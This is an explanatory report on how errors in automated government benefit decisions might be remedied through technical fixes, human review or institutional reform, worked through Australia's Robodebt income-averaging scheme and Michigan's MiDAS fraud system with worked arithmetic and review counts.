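# Technical fixes, human oversight or institutional reform: how to remedy errors in automated government decisions

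## How benefit decisions are automated and the three proposed remedies

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, how much it pays, whose claim needs investigating and who must repay money. An *automated decision system* is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person. The simplest put a formula from a statute into code, while others learn from past cases. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection, describes how systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each sent wrongful accusations or demands to at least tens of thousands of people.

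The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that its members use AI in social protection mainly to support clients, automate back-office work and detect fraud, often in small trials. Older kinds of automation are used much more widely, though it is hard to say exactly how widely. In the United States, *Benefits Decoded*, a project at Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, uses public records requests to find out which programmes in which states use algorithms at all.

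Reformers offer three kinds of remedy. A *technical fix* changes the system's data, rules, model or threshold (the score above which it flags a claim). *Human oversight*, also called keeping a human in the loop, requires an official to review or approve the system's output, or gives an official the power to change it. *Institutional reform* changes the law, budget, incentives, staffing and appeals around the software, and who answers for mistakes. Which remedy helps depends a good deal on the stage of a claim at which the error arises.

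### The path of one claim

Agencies can automate part or all of a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, distinguishes systems that help establish facts, systems that recommend a decision to an official and systems that make the decision.

A hypothetical café worker with irregular shifts applies for an income top-up. Software first compares what she declared with records other agencies hold, such as wages her employer reported to the tax office. Adams, writing for the OECD, describes agencies linking their databases to automatically assess eligibility, adjust payments and, in some cases, enrol people. The café worker has fewer forms to send if the records are right, but if her employer reported her March wages in April, the comparison shows a discrepancy she did not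 cause.

Next, software applies the programme's formula to the matched figures to calculate an amount. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, relies heavily on this kind of automation, and Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About* (2024) criticises it for reducing people's payments unpredictably. One risky shortcut is *income averaging*, which estimates what someone earned in each short period by spreading their earnings evenly over a longer one. Suppose the café worker earned $5,200 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her shifts. Averaging puts her at $400 a week throughout, so the computer shows $400 of undeclared income for each of the seven weeks in which she truthfully reported no income.

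A discrepancy like that can produce a flag, which marks the file as needing attention. A predictive model can also flag a claim with no discrepancy if it resembles earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing such a model to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff examine, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says its staff will always make the decision on those claims.

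When a case is flagged, the agency can keep paying until someone has reviewed it, or the software can stop the payment at once. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, cites a 1988 US statute that forbids agencies to cut anyone off because of a computer match before they verify it and let the person respond. It argues that agencies now follow the form of such protections without the substance. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes an Australian case from August 2025, in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated a system that had not been updated after the law changed and was automatically cancelling income support without considering jobseekers' circumstances.

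In the last step, the software adds up what it has computed as past overpayments, sometimes adds a penalty, and issues a demand for the debt. The amount looks like an established fact, although it rests on an estimate made several steps earlier, and the café worker has to find old payslips to disprove it. Gilman lists this shift in the burden of proof among the faults the failed systems shared.

### Rules and predictions

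A *rule-based system* applies rules that people wrote, such as a formula for care hours. A *predictive model* learns from past cases to give a new case a risk score. Zajko (2023) observes in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that rule-based software suits many kinds of eligibility screening, while machine learning appeals to fraud investigators because it is good at finding patterns in data.

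Rule-based systems and predictive models go wrong in different ways. An error in a rule-based system can usually be traced to a line of code that contradicts a section of the act. The same facts always give the same answer, so the system repeats the mistake until somebody corrects it. A predictive model may have no faulty line to find. Even when it works as its builders intended, it will misjudge some people, because some correct claims look like incorrect ones in the data. If past investigators looked harder at particular groups, the model learns that pattern as well.

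Neither kind handles discretion well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide warns agencies to look for statutory wording such as "may" or "fit and proper person", which signals that the legislature wanted a judgement about the individual. An agency that codes such a provision replaces that judgement with a guess at what it would usually be.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from two American advocacy organisations, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) treat the two kinds of software together because either can misstate a statute or run on bad inputs. They also argue that an automated failure harms more people than an official's mistake and is harder to trace, harder for the person affected to contest, and harder to repair. An error in code can therefore be difficult to fix even if it sits in one place.

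### What 71 court files show

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (*Public Administration Review*, 2025), Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets from lawsuits in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food assistance. She found that results departed from the law when flawed data, problematic design choices or inherent limits of the system distorted the translation of statutory requirements into computation.

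The café worker could run into all of these. Wages her employer reported late are flawed data, and income averaging is a design choice. If she missed an appointment because her child was ill, and the online form has no field for that, better wage data will not help, because the system has only the categories someone built into it.

Court files can show how automated systems fail, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they contain only the disputes that someone noticed, understood and had the means to bring. Earlier work by the same researcher suggests that many errors never reach court. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), a dissertation based on interviews, court opinions, expert reports and deposition transcripts, found that claimants struggled to establish before a lawsuit whether a decision was wrong. They got little explanation and did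 not understand the system, and questioning it in administrative hearings was futile. Lawsuits are still worth studying, because the same material exposed kinds of error that formal audits miss.

Gules-Guctas concludes from the 71 dockets that these errors are a governance problem with legal, organisational and technical parts, and she wants coordinated oversight of all of them instead of troubleshooting after the fact. The list of causes does not prove this on its own, because bad data and bad design seem like problems a competent technical team could fix. It is harder to explain why, in so many places, nobody fixed them before the claimants went to court.

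### The case for each remedy

The case for a technical fix begins with officials, who are slow when working without software and can read the same file differently. Software treats the same facts the same way and can work through a backlog overnight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide lists consistency and efficiency among the benefits of a well-designed system, and the OECD sees potential for faster, more accurate eligibility decisions and less discrimination by staff. Neither body presents these hoped-for benefits as measured results. The argument is still sound within limits, because if the software is at fault, one correction can reach every claimant, whereas the benefits of retraining thousands of officials will reach claimants unevenly.

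Human oversight is one response to the missing field on the form. An official can ask the café worker what happened, look at her payslips and *override* the system, replacing its result with a different decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe several arrangements. The official may keep or change a finished output, treat it as one input among others, or supply information and leave the final decision to the software. All of these require time, training, relevant information and real authority. Human involvement also has public support. In a 2022 Australian survey cited by the OECD, about four in five respondents preferred human contact and discretion in health and social care to the speed and accuracy that AI might bring.

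The main worry about human review is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* raises another, arguing that review may come too late once an algorithm has defined the categories and shifted the burden of proof.

Advocates of institutional reform ask who pays when the software is wrong. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems and argues that the decisive factor is who bears the cost of a *false positive*, a person wrongly flagged for error or fraud. An agency that must keep paying until it proves its case has a reason to avoid false positives. An agency that can stop paying at once has much less reason to, and its mistakes may even appear in the accounts as savings. Dedyaev adds that a front-line official could soften a written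 rule for one person, but softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system. Dedyaev argues that human review does not remove this difficulty, citing Ben Green's survey of 41 oversight policies, which found that review often gives little meaningful control.

Incentives also shape what agencies buy. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states facing federal penalties for errors in food assistance are spending millions on AI to scan applications. Zajko argues that the central problems, such as constant suspicion of claimants and opaque decisions, are much older than AI and that people wrongly blame AI for them.

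Few people defend only one remedy. Gilman's proposals draw on all three and include testing before deployment, compulsory data reporting, fewer burdens on applicants and human review of algorithmic decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2%, or 2,000, are wrong. That 2% is the *base rate*. A predictive model catches 90% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, so 73% of the 6,700 people it flags have done nothing wrong. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-flag rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

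$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}=\frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.02\times 0.90+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 0.27$$

This model is fairly good by ordinary standards, since it classifies 94.9% of claims correctly. But correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging 5% of them affects many people. If 10% of claims were wrong, the same model would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones. Real reviews can find errors as rarely as the flags in this example do. IBTimes UK reports research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identified a payment error.

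| Change | Correct flags that stand | False flags that stand | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| Model's false-flag rate falls to 2.5% | 1,800 | 2,450 | 58% |
| Reviewer rejects half the false flags | 1,800 | 2,450 | 58% |
| Both | 1,800 | 1,225 | 40% |

A better model and a reviewer give identical totals in the table, but they affect claimants differently. With the better model, 2,450 people never hear from the agency. With the reviewer, those people wait for an official to clear them, and officials must open 6,700 files instead of 4,250. The table also overstates how well both remedies work, because raising the threshold to reduce false flags will usually let more wrong claims through, and a reviewer who mistakenly dismisses one correct flag in ten lets through another 180 wrong claims.

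The table does not cover the rule on when to suspend payments, which an agency can change without changing the model. If payments continue until an official confirms a flag, the 4,900 people face some lost time and worry. If payments stop immediately, they lose their income until an official reviews their case.

Now suppose the rule itself is unlawful and is the only ground for calling those 2,000 claims wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used an unlawful rule when it raised debts through income averaging. All 6,700 flagged people now have a grievance, including the 1,800 whom the model flagged "correctly". Halving the false-flag rate would still leave 4,250 people with a grievance. A perfect model would leave 2,000, including 200 whom the worse model would have missed. A reviewer who checks only whether the software followed the rule would approve all 2,000 of those flags.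 The remedy has to come from someone with authority over the rule, such as a court, a legislature, or a government lawyer whose advice the agency must follow.

### What would count as evidence

Testing a technical fix means measuring the error rate before and after the change, on the same claims, against answers that do not come from the system being tested. Escher and Banovic (2020) show one way to get such answers in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*. They translated eligibility guidelines into their own code, ran households modelled from census data through both their code and a real screening tool, and looked for conflicts. The method exposed major errors, with reproducible examples. Claims that auditors have already examined can also provide these answers. The ISSA, an international association of social security bodies, catalogues a study that tests seven machine-learning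 models on 16 years of US audit and policy data about unemployment claims. Any such test should count the people whom the system wrongly flags as well as the money it saves. Because the test takes the guidelines as given, it will not reveal whether a guideline is unlawful.

An official's signature on a decision is very weak evidence that oversight works. The important measures are how often reviewers change the computer's output and whether the outputs they change are the wrong ones. The *reversal rate*, the share of re-examined decisions that reviewers or judges overturn, is ambiguous by itself. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers approve its outputs without checking them, and a rate of 60% among appealed decisions is weak evidence of how many other decisions were wrong. Giving officials the same cases with and without the computer's output would be more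 informative, as would planting known errors among their files and counting how many they find.

Institutional reform is the hardest remedy to test, because laws, budgets and software tend to change together. The best evidence would come from an agency that kept its software, changed its suspension rule or its appeals, and then wronged fewer people. Comparisons between agencies are weaker evidence. Dedyaev contrasts a homelessness prevention system in Los Angeles County, which places the burden of errors on the government, with Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and treats them as the same class of predictive model with opposite results. Gilman describes the Michigan system as, by all appearances, rule-based. If she is right, the two systems differ in their technology as well as in who bears the burden of errors. They also differ in purpose, since one is used to find people to help and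 the other to find people to penalise. The comparison alone therefore cannot show which of these differences explains the opposite results.

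## Australia's Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied by computer

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government used to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services developed it, the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that April. The scheme's central method was income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted more than four years. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act.

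### From tax record to debt

Australia's unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings fortnightly to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office held a coarser record, the total each employer had paid a worker over the year. The automated scheme combined them like this:

1. Software matched the annual total from the tax office against the fortnightly earnings that the recipient had reported to Centrelink.
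2. Where the two disagreed, the department sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's figure on a website.
3. A recipient who disputed the figure had to find payslips, sometimes for a job that had ended years before.
4. If the recipient sent nothing, or simply confirmed the annual total, the software averaged that total over the fortnights of the recorded employment.
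5. The software recalculated the benefit for every fortnight, and the department demanded the difference as a debt.

A worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13, has an income of A$26,000 for the year. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income each time. If the employer's tax record covers the whole year, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit.

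The size of the debt depends on the benefit formula. Suppose, in round figures, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be due A$150. Write *B*(*y*) for the benefit due on a fortnight's income *y*, with *y<sub>t</sub>* for her true income in fortnight *t* and *ȳ* for the average. The software's debt over the 13 fortnights of her claim is

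$$\sum_{t=1}^{13}\bigl[B(y_t)-B(\bar y)\bigr]=13\times(600-150)=5{,}850$$

She owes nothing, but the department demands A$5,850. Averaging creates no false debt for someone whose pay never varies, but it can for people who move in and out of work. The technical fix would have been different data, such as the records that employers now send to the tax office each payday. Better programming would not have helped, because nobody can recover 26 fortnightly figures from one annual total.

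*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) identifies three legal faults in the scheme. The department used average income where the act required actual income. It made recipients disprove debts that it should have had to prove. Its debt decisions also had no evidence to support them, because an average does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017. Michigan's unemployment agency also used averaging, spreading wages across weeks.

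### Manual checks, the 2016 system and its successors

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Carney describes the scheme as little more than the full automation of that process, with human investigation and oversight removed. Officials working by hand had calculated about 20,000 debts a year. They could look at the file, talk to the recipient and ask an employer for pay records. The automated version of 2016, the Online Compliance Intervention, left recipients to deal with a website and raised the number of debts to 20,000 a week.

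By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department replaced the first version early in 2017 and its successor in October 2018. The later versions gave recipients more help from staff and let them use bank statements if they had no payslips. The review counts below come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

| Version | Volume | Who had to find the evidence | If no evidence turned up |
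|---|---|---|---|
| Manual checks | About 20,000 debts a year | An official, who could ask the employer | The official sometimes averaged |
| Online Compliance Intervention, 2016 | 220,439 reviews | The recipient, through a website | The software averaged |
| Employment Income Confirmation, from early 2017 | 681,292 reviews | The recipient, with more help from staff | Averaging continued |
| Check and Update Past Income, from October 2018 | 247,459 reviews | The recipient, with more help from staff | Averaging continued |

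About 81% of the automated scheme's reviews therefore took place under the two versions with more staff. The share of false debts may differ, because not every review produced a debt. The rule did not change until November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

### The warnings

Officials devised Robodebt to meet savings targets. Carney puts the projected savings at A$4 billion or more, and the Royal Commission judged the projections unrealistic. It also traced how officials set aside doubts about the scheme's legality. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before cabinet saw the proposal, that this kind of averaging might not comply with the legislation. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department left that advice in draft.

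According to Holmes, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. A month earlier, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had warned on national television that people with debts might end up in prison. The government then defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media.

Recipients who reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could remake a benefit decision, often won. Carney counts around 210 first-level rulings against Robodebt, and the government appealed none of them. Hearings at that level were private, and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public ruling that the department might have had to apply to everyone. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, treats the failure to appeal as deliberate. Officials also delayed the formal "decision" that a person needed before going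 to the tribunal. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman made little use of its strong investigative powers, and its published reports omitted its doubts about the scheme's legality. Part of the explanation emerged in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) recounts that one had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled Department of Social Services staff who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by Scott Morrison, the minister who had put the measure forward. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) adds that the investigation cleared him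 of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled cabinet.

The Federal Court stopped the averaging in November 2019, when it made orders in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, that her debt was unlawful. A class action followed. Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion for the government to repay or write off. The first settlement, in 2020, added A$112 million in compensation. Claimants appealed against that amount as inadequate, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, or A$548.5 million including costs. Together, these amounts come to about A$2.4 billion. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would receive compensation and that the government planned to exempt it from tax and income tests.

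### Would officials have prevented the harm?

The Royal Commission called the removal of human involvement a "key factor" in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission found the system extremely rigid, with coded rules that stayed in place until a person changed them, and wanted human agency at the centre of future systems.

Raising 794,000 debts would have taken about 40 years at the manual rate and 40 weeks at the automated rate. Officials also checked with employers, which the software did not do. In the example above, one call to the employer would have shown that the job ended halfway through the year and eliminated the A$5,850 debt.

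However, an official told to use averaging would also arrive at A$5,850. Officials had used averaging before 2015, and Morrison called it a longstanding practice in his statement. The 2017 and 2018 versions of the scheme come closest to testing whether human involvement would fix the problem. The department brought staff back into the process but kept the rule, and it went on raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

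The later versions do not show whether thorough manual investigation would have worked at that volume, because the extra staff helped recipients through the process but did not take back the job of finding the pay records. Manual investigation would certainly have cost far more, and the scheme's purpose was to save money.

Speed also did damage, because the faster debts were raised, the more people the mistake reached before a court could act. Some recipients had won at the tribunal by February 2017, but the government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until 33 months later. Officials working at the old manual rate would have raised about 55,000 debts in that time, some of them correct. Removing people from the process therefore explains much of the scale of Robodebt, but it does not explain why the debts were false, and they were still false after people were brought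 back.

### The recommendations in late 2026

The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected the other, a proposal to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information law, which it counted as a "closing observation" rather than a recommendation.

By accepting the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, the government committed only to considering changes. Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and access to the algorithms for independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* accurately reported the 2023 response as a promise to consider both. The Australian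 Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still lists both as ongoing.

As of early December 2026, neither exists. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Little followed in public until July 2026, when the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. The department had set no date for a draft, according to a Vietnamese news report of November 2026, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The same report covers a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, that Australia risks another Robodebt. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear, and it is not the audit body that Holmes described.

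Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

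Disclosure rules are further along. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or directly inform, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). This may tell people that an agency uses automation but, according to Carney, not how the system works. iTnews reports that the information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four already disclosed doing so.

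Other reforms have gone further. Budget proposals must now state whether they need a change in the law and summarise any legal issues for cabinet. This directly addresses the omission of 2015, but it depends on officials being candid. In 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It can publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers and departments. A 2025 act gave the Ombudsman more access to agency records and obliged officials to assist its investigations.

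OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, tells departments that a system making decisions under an act needs express authority in law. The guidance applies when a department prepares legislation. Robodebt's sponsors never sought legislation to permit averaging, so the guidance alone would probably not have reached them.

### Carney's case that the causes remain

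Carney tests the reforms by imagining that a future government introduces a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except the illegality. The people affected might not learn how it worked, because cabinet documents remain secret. They could seek review, but if they did so as rarely as Robodebt's recipients, the tribunal would hear one case in 2,000. The tribunal could refer a pattern of errors to the department, which would have to report its response within three months but would not have to fix the problem. The Federal Court ended Robodebt on a point of law that a lawful scheme would not raise.

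Centrelink's systems misapplied the law on earnings from a work fortnight that overlapped two benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The department suspended recovery of the overpayments reasonably promptly after a tribunal ruling in 2024. The new tribunal referred the problem to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, as its first systemic referral, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament eventually changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary.

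In the second episode, outdated software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments automatically after an April 2022 amendment had made cancellation discretionary. The department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem, and the tribunal never detected it. The new arrangements therefore responded well to an error that had already reached the tribunal, but missed this one, which had not.

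Carney's deeper objection is to the budget process, and he draws on the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who traces Robodebt to the way Australian departments must find savings. One department sets benefit policy and another delivers the payments. The second cannot change entitlements, so it can save money only by running its services more cheaply or by pursuing recipients harder, and automated debt recovery does both. Governments also keep large savings measures secret until budget day, so they cannot consult claimants beforehand. Carney wants such schemes to start as trials that officials can change after hearing from users, and the finance department would have to accept that the promised savings may shrink.

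He also wants the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation carried out in full, with a regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He opposes lighter rules for "low-risk" systems. In the earnings case, each fortnight's error was small, so a risk assessment might have rated the system harmless while large debts built up.

His argument is strongest when it relies on the appeal figures, since a remedy that reaches one debt in 2,000 cannot correct a mass error unless someone applies the result to everybody else. The budget explanation is plausible but harder to establish. Many departments face savings targets without producing a Robodebt, and this one also needed officials who set legal advice aside. The old Ombudsman had the powers it needed but was timid, and a new regulator might be too. Holmes had a similar doubt about her own proposals, and wrote that whether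 the public service could prevent a repeat "will depend on the will of the government of the day".

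## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: error rates with and without staff

Michigan comes closer than Robodebt to testing whether officials who investigate each case catch an automated system's errors. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later re-examined the cases and reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. Much of that gap may have little to do with the staff, so it may not be strong evidence for human oversight.

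### From a wage record to a fraud finding

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, who heard a lawsuit over MiDAS, called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded. Gilman was therefore right to call it rule-based.

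Under Michigan law, fraud means an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation. The software could compare wage records, but it had no way to establish intent. It worked as follows, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*:

1. The software compared the pay that employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefit. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software averaged the quarter's pay over its 13 weeks.
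2. A mismatch produced a flag, and the software issued a questionnaire by post or through the person's online account. People who had chosen email received a generic message telling them to check the account, with no mention of fraud.
3. The questionnaire asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers, one of which was "I needed the money".
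4. If no reply came within 10 days (14 by post), the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the person ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied any intent.
5. The software sent one notice about the overpayment, another about the fraud and a list of the sums due. The penalty was usually double an overpayment below $500 and four times a larger one, with interest of 1% a month.
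6. After 30 days without an appeal, the agency could seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job that February. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency spread his pay over the whole quarter, at about $723.62 a week. As in Robodebt, averaging led to a debt, but Michigan also accused him of fraud.

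Other accusations began with reports from employers, such as one that Carmelita Colvin had quit her cleaning job, which would have made her ineligible for benefits. Colvin thought she had been laid off, and her employer later conceded at a hearing that the report was based on second-hand accounts. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation. By then, a sheriff's office had refused to hire Colvin because of the accusation.

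MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years. Many of the people it flagged no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their accounts, and some had moved. The agency kept mailing letters to addresses even after earlier letters sent there had been returned.

### Reconciling the counts

The agency reviewed the computer-only cases in 2016, and the Associated Press (2017) reported the result. The agency began reviewing the cases with staff involvement in 2017. It published a partial count for these cases in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final totals that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

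| Who made the finding | Early count: reversed | Final count: reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 20,965 of 22,427 (93%) | 85% of 40,195 |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 6,872 of 14,454 (47.5%) | 44% of 22,589 |
| All cases | – | 43,928 of 62,784 (70%) |

The exact total of 43,928 comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

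The well-known 93% figure describes only the first batch. By August, the computer-only category had grown by 17,768 cases. If the category still included the entire first batch, reviewers reversed about 74% of the added cases. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% figure to more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the error rate the completed review found.

Meanwhile, the agency's count of cases in the staff category fell from about 30,000 in January 2017 (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017) to 28,000 in May and 22,589 in August. The most likely explanation is that officials opened the files and found less staff involvement than they had expected.

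Some of the other discrepancies come from counting cases as people. The final review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved on appeal. Adding them brings the total to 67,739 cases, which the agency said involved 49,910 people. Judge Lawson's opinion refers to 67,740 "individuals" on a state spreadsheet, almost certainly the same cases. The common estimate of 40,000 falsely accused people is consistent with the 43,928 reversed findings, since one person could have several. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports reversals for nearly 40,000 residents.

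During the litigation the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings might have come from automatic decisions, but its final count attributes 64% of the reviewed cases to the computer. The share depends on what counts as a human decision. MiDAS logged each stage of a case under an employee's name, or under the word "batch" if the software had acted. In Kristen Mendyk's case an employee opened the file, and the software issued the decision and closed the case within seconds, outside office hours. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the finding.

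### Did staff reduce the errors?

There is some reason to think they did. The agency said the staff cases included contact with the claimant, which can reveal facts missing from wage records. In 15% of the reversals among those cases, reviewers had reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who contacted these claimants in 2014 might have prevented the accusations.

But the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. US Department of Labor monitors found that in most of the intentional-fraud cases they examined, the software had made the finding because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. The agency later reviewed its decisions and overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. A category made up largely of such cases would therefore have a very high reversal rate, whether staff or software had decided them.

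A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers overturn every finding that rests on silence and 40% of all the others. If *d* is the share of findings that rest on silence, the reversal rate is

$$d+0.4(1-d)$$

The rate is 85% when *d* is 75% and 44% when *d* is about 7%. The example reproduces both of the agency's final figures even though it assumes that staff make no difference. In reality, staff also handled some cases in which the claimant had never replied, and nobody has published the true shares. Still, the raw gap of 41 percentage points cannot be read as the effect of adding a person.

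A second problem was the agency's practice of averaging wages over a quarter, which the Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency had done this in 72% of the reversals among the staff cases, or about 4,950 of 6,872. Changing that rule would have prevented most of these errors. Without those cases, reviewers would have reversed about 1,920 of 9,500 findings, or 20%.

The rules staff followed can explain why they let these findings through, even without automation bias. According to Lawson, officials who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud either way. A lawyer for the accused told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards remained after people took over from the computer.

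CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that helped plan and manage the project, had advised the agency to keep an examiner in the process and have MiDAS only recommend decisions. But an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation and not to accept one, so even this form of human oversight would have made it easier to accuse someone than to clear them.

### What a reversal means

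The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. For them, the fraud accusation was false even if part of the debt was real. A fraud finding could greatly increase the bill. Patti Jo Cahoo's was $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and $28,380 for the penalty.

In other cases, nobody established what had happened. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. Some of those claimants may have worked while drawing benefits. Only 5% of the reversals in the May count concluded that there had been no overpayment. The 70% is therefore a better measure of how often the agency lacked proof of fraud than of how many people had made no mistake.

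The fraud findings that reviewers upheld are also uncertain, because the agency was reviewing its own work. Administrative law judges were harsher, affirming 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that they reversed or dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency. But people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, and the same judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud appeals.

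About one in 14 Michigan cases was decided on appeal, compared with one in 2,000 Robodebt debts. A far larger share of the accused in Michigan reached a judge, but each ruling still helped only the person who appealed.

### Savings, staff cuts and penalties

MiDAS grew out of a financial crisis in which Michigan owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment costs after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Bridge Michigan reports that auditors thought staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants, and estimated that this might have led to $158 million to $278 million in overpayments over three years. CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too punitive. The state's 2010 request for bids made lower operating costs the priority, and the 2013 budget cut more than 500 agency jobs.

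The agency recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter using MiDAS, up from $31 million in the quarter before. Michigan's 400% penalty was by far the highest in the country, according to Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the accused. Someone who had received $10,000 in benefits could owe $50,000 before interest.

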